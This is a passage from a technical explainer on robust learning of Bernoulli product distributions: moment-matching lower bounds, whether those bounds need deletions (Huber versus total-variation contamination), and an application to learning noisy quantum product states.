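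The simplest way to hide δ is to take the records with the most 1s in the hidden set and set those bits to 0. At ε = 1%, these records have four or more 1s, and the change lowers the average number of 1s by about 0.044. The chance of T ones is roughly 1/T!, so as ε shrinks, the number of 1s in each of these records grows roughly as log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε), which is where the formula comes from.

The full construction must match several moments, not only the average. It changes the probabilities of counts from 0 up to a fraction of that size, raising some and lowering others. The earlier proof relied on the number of 1s among many fair bits being nearly Gaussian, which fails when the average count is one. Arulandu and colleagues instead prove a general result about matching moments on whole numbers. The main step shows that a low-degree polynomial cannot be much larger between whole numbers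 than at them. To improve the error by a further factor of L, an SQ algorithm needs complexity of roughly d^(log L), ignoring lower-order factors in the exponent.

The separation between the two tasks concerns very small ε. At ε = 1%, the simplest attack on rare bits hides a TV distance of about 0.016, while reflecting the tail of a count of fair bits hides about 0.021. By this comparison, rare bits become the worst case only when ε falls to about 10⁻¹⁸. The result explains the form of the best possible guarantee, but rare bits aren't necessarily much harder in practice once the learner uses the right measure of error.

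### Whether the lower bounds need deletion

Both constructions lower some probabilities and raise others, so they need an adversary who can delete. They don't work for Huber's adversary, and simple calculations suggest that no small repair would fix this.

For fair bits, as for Gaussians, if added records do not raise the variance of the hidden count, they can shift its average by at most about ε standard deviations. The unavoidable error is of the same order.

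For rare bits, suppose that the hidden count averages 1 − δ and Huber's adversary adds records with more 1s to raise the average to 1. The added records must average 1 + δ/ε ones. They also contain extra pairs of 1s, and the total number of pairs can match that of clean data with average 1 only if δ is at most about 1.6ε. If the true average is above 1, additions help the adversary even less, because they can lower the average to no less than 1 − ε times its true value.

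Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in 2017 that, for the broader family of distributions with Gaussian-like tails, an adversary who only adds samples can force an error of order ε√log(1/ε). That family includes Gaussians with one tail removed, and Huber's adversary can add the tail back. This argument does not apply to Bernoulli product distributions, because removing one tail of a count of ones would make the bits dependent.

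None of this shows that a fast algorithm with error O(ε) exists for bits under Huber contamination. The additive-only algorithm for Gaussians relies on the data looking the same in every direction, and on the median to locate the mean along the few directions that remain. Bits look different along different directions, and the median of a count of rare 1s can't locate the mean, because it is 1 whether the average is 1 or 1.09. For a single known set of bits, the learner could instead use the share of records with no 1s, which falls steadily as the average rises. Extending that idea to many unknown sets would need new work.

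Nobody appears to have published an algorithm that does better on Bernoulli products under Huber contamination than under TV contamination, and the papers that prove these lower bounds leave open whether one exists.

### Quantum states

Arulandu and colleagues developed their algorithm to learn quantum states. A product mixed state describes d independent, possibly noisy qubits, so measuring each qubit gives d independent bits. If the real state is within ε of a product state in trace distance, the quantum counterpart of TV distance, then every measurement gives TV-contaminated data with budget at most ε. The learner first measures the qubits along three standard axes and uses a robust mean estimate to find the best axis for each qubit. It then measures fresh copies along those axes and runs the new algorithm. Nearly noiseless qubits give very unbalanced bits, so the learner needs the guarantee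 in TV distance. The final error is again O(ε·log(1/ε)), with about d²/ε² copies of the state. This was the first efficient method of its kind for any class of noisy states. *Finding Gaussian Structure in Bosonic States* (Arulandu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly applies robust Gaussian estimators to states of light. Its second stage counts photons, which removes the constant factor from the error. Measurements that produce only Gaussian data cannot always do this without exponentially many copies.
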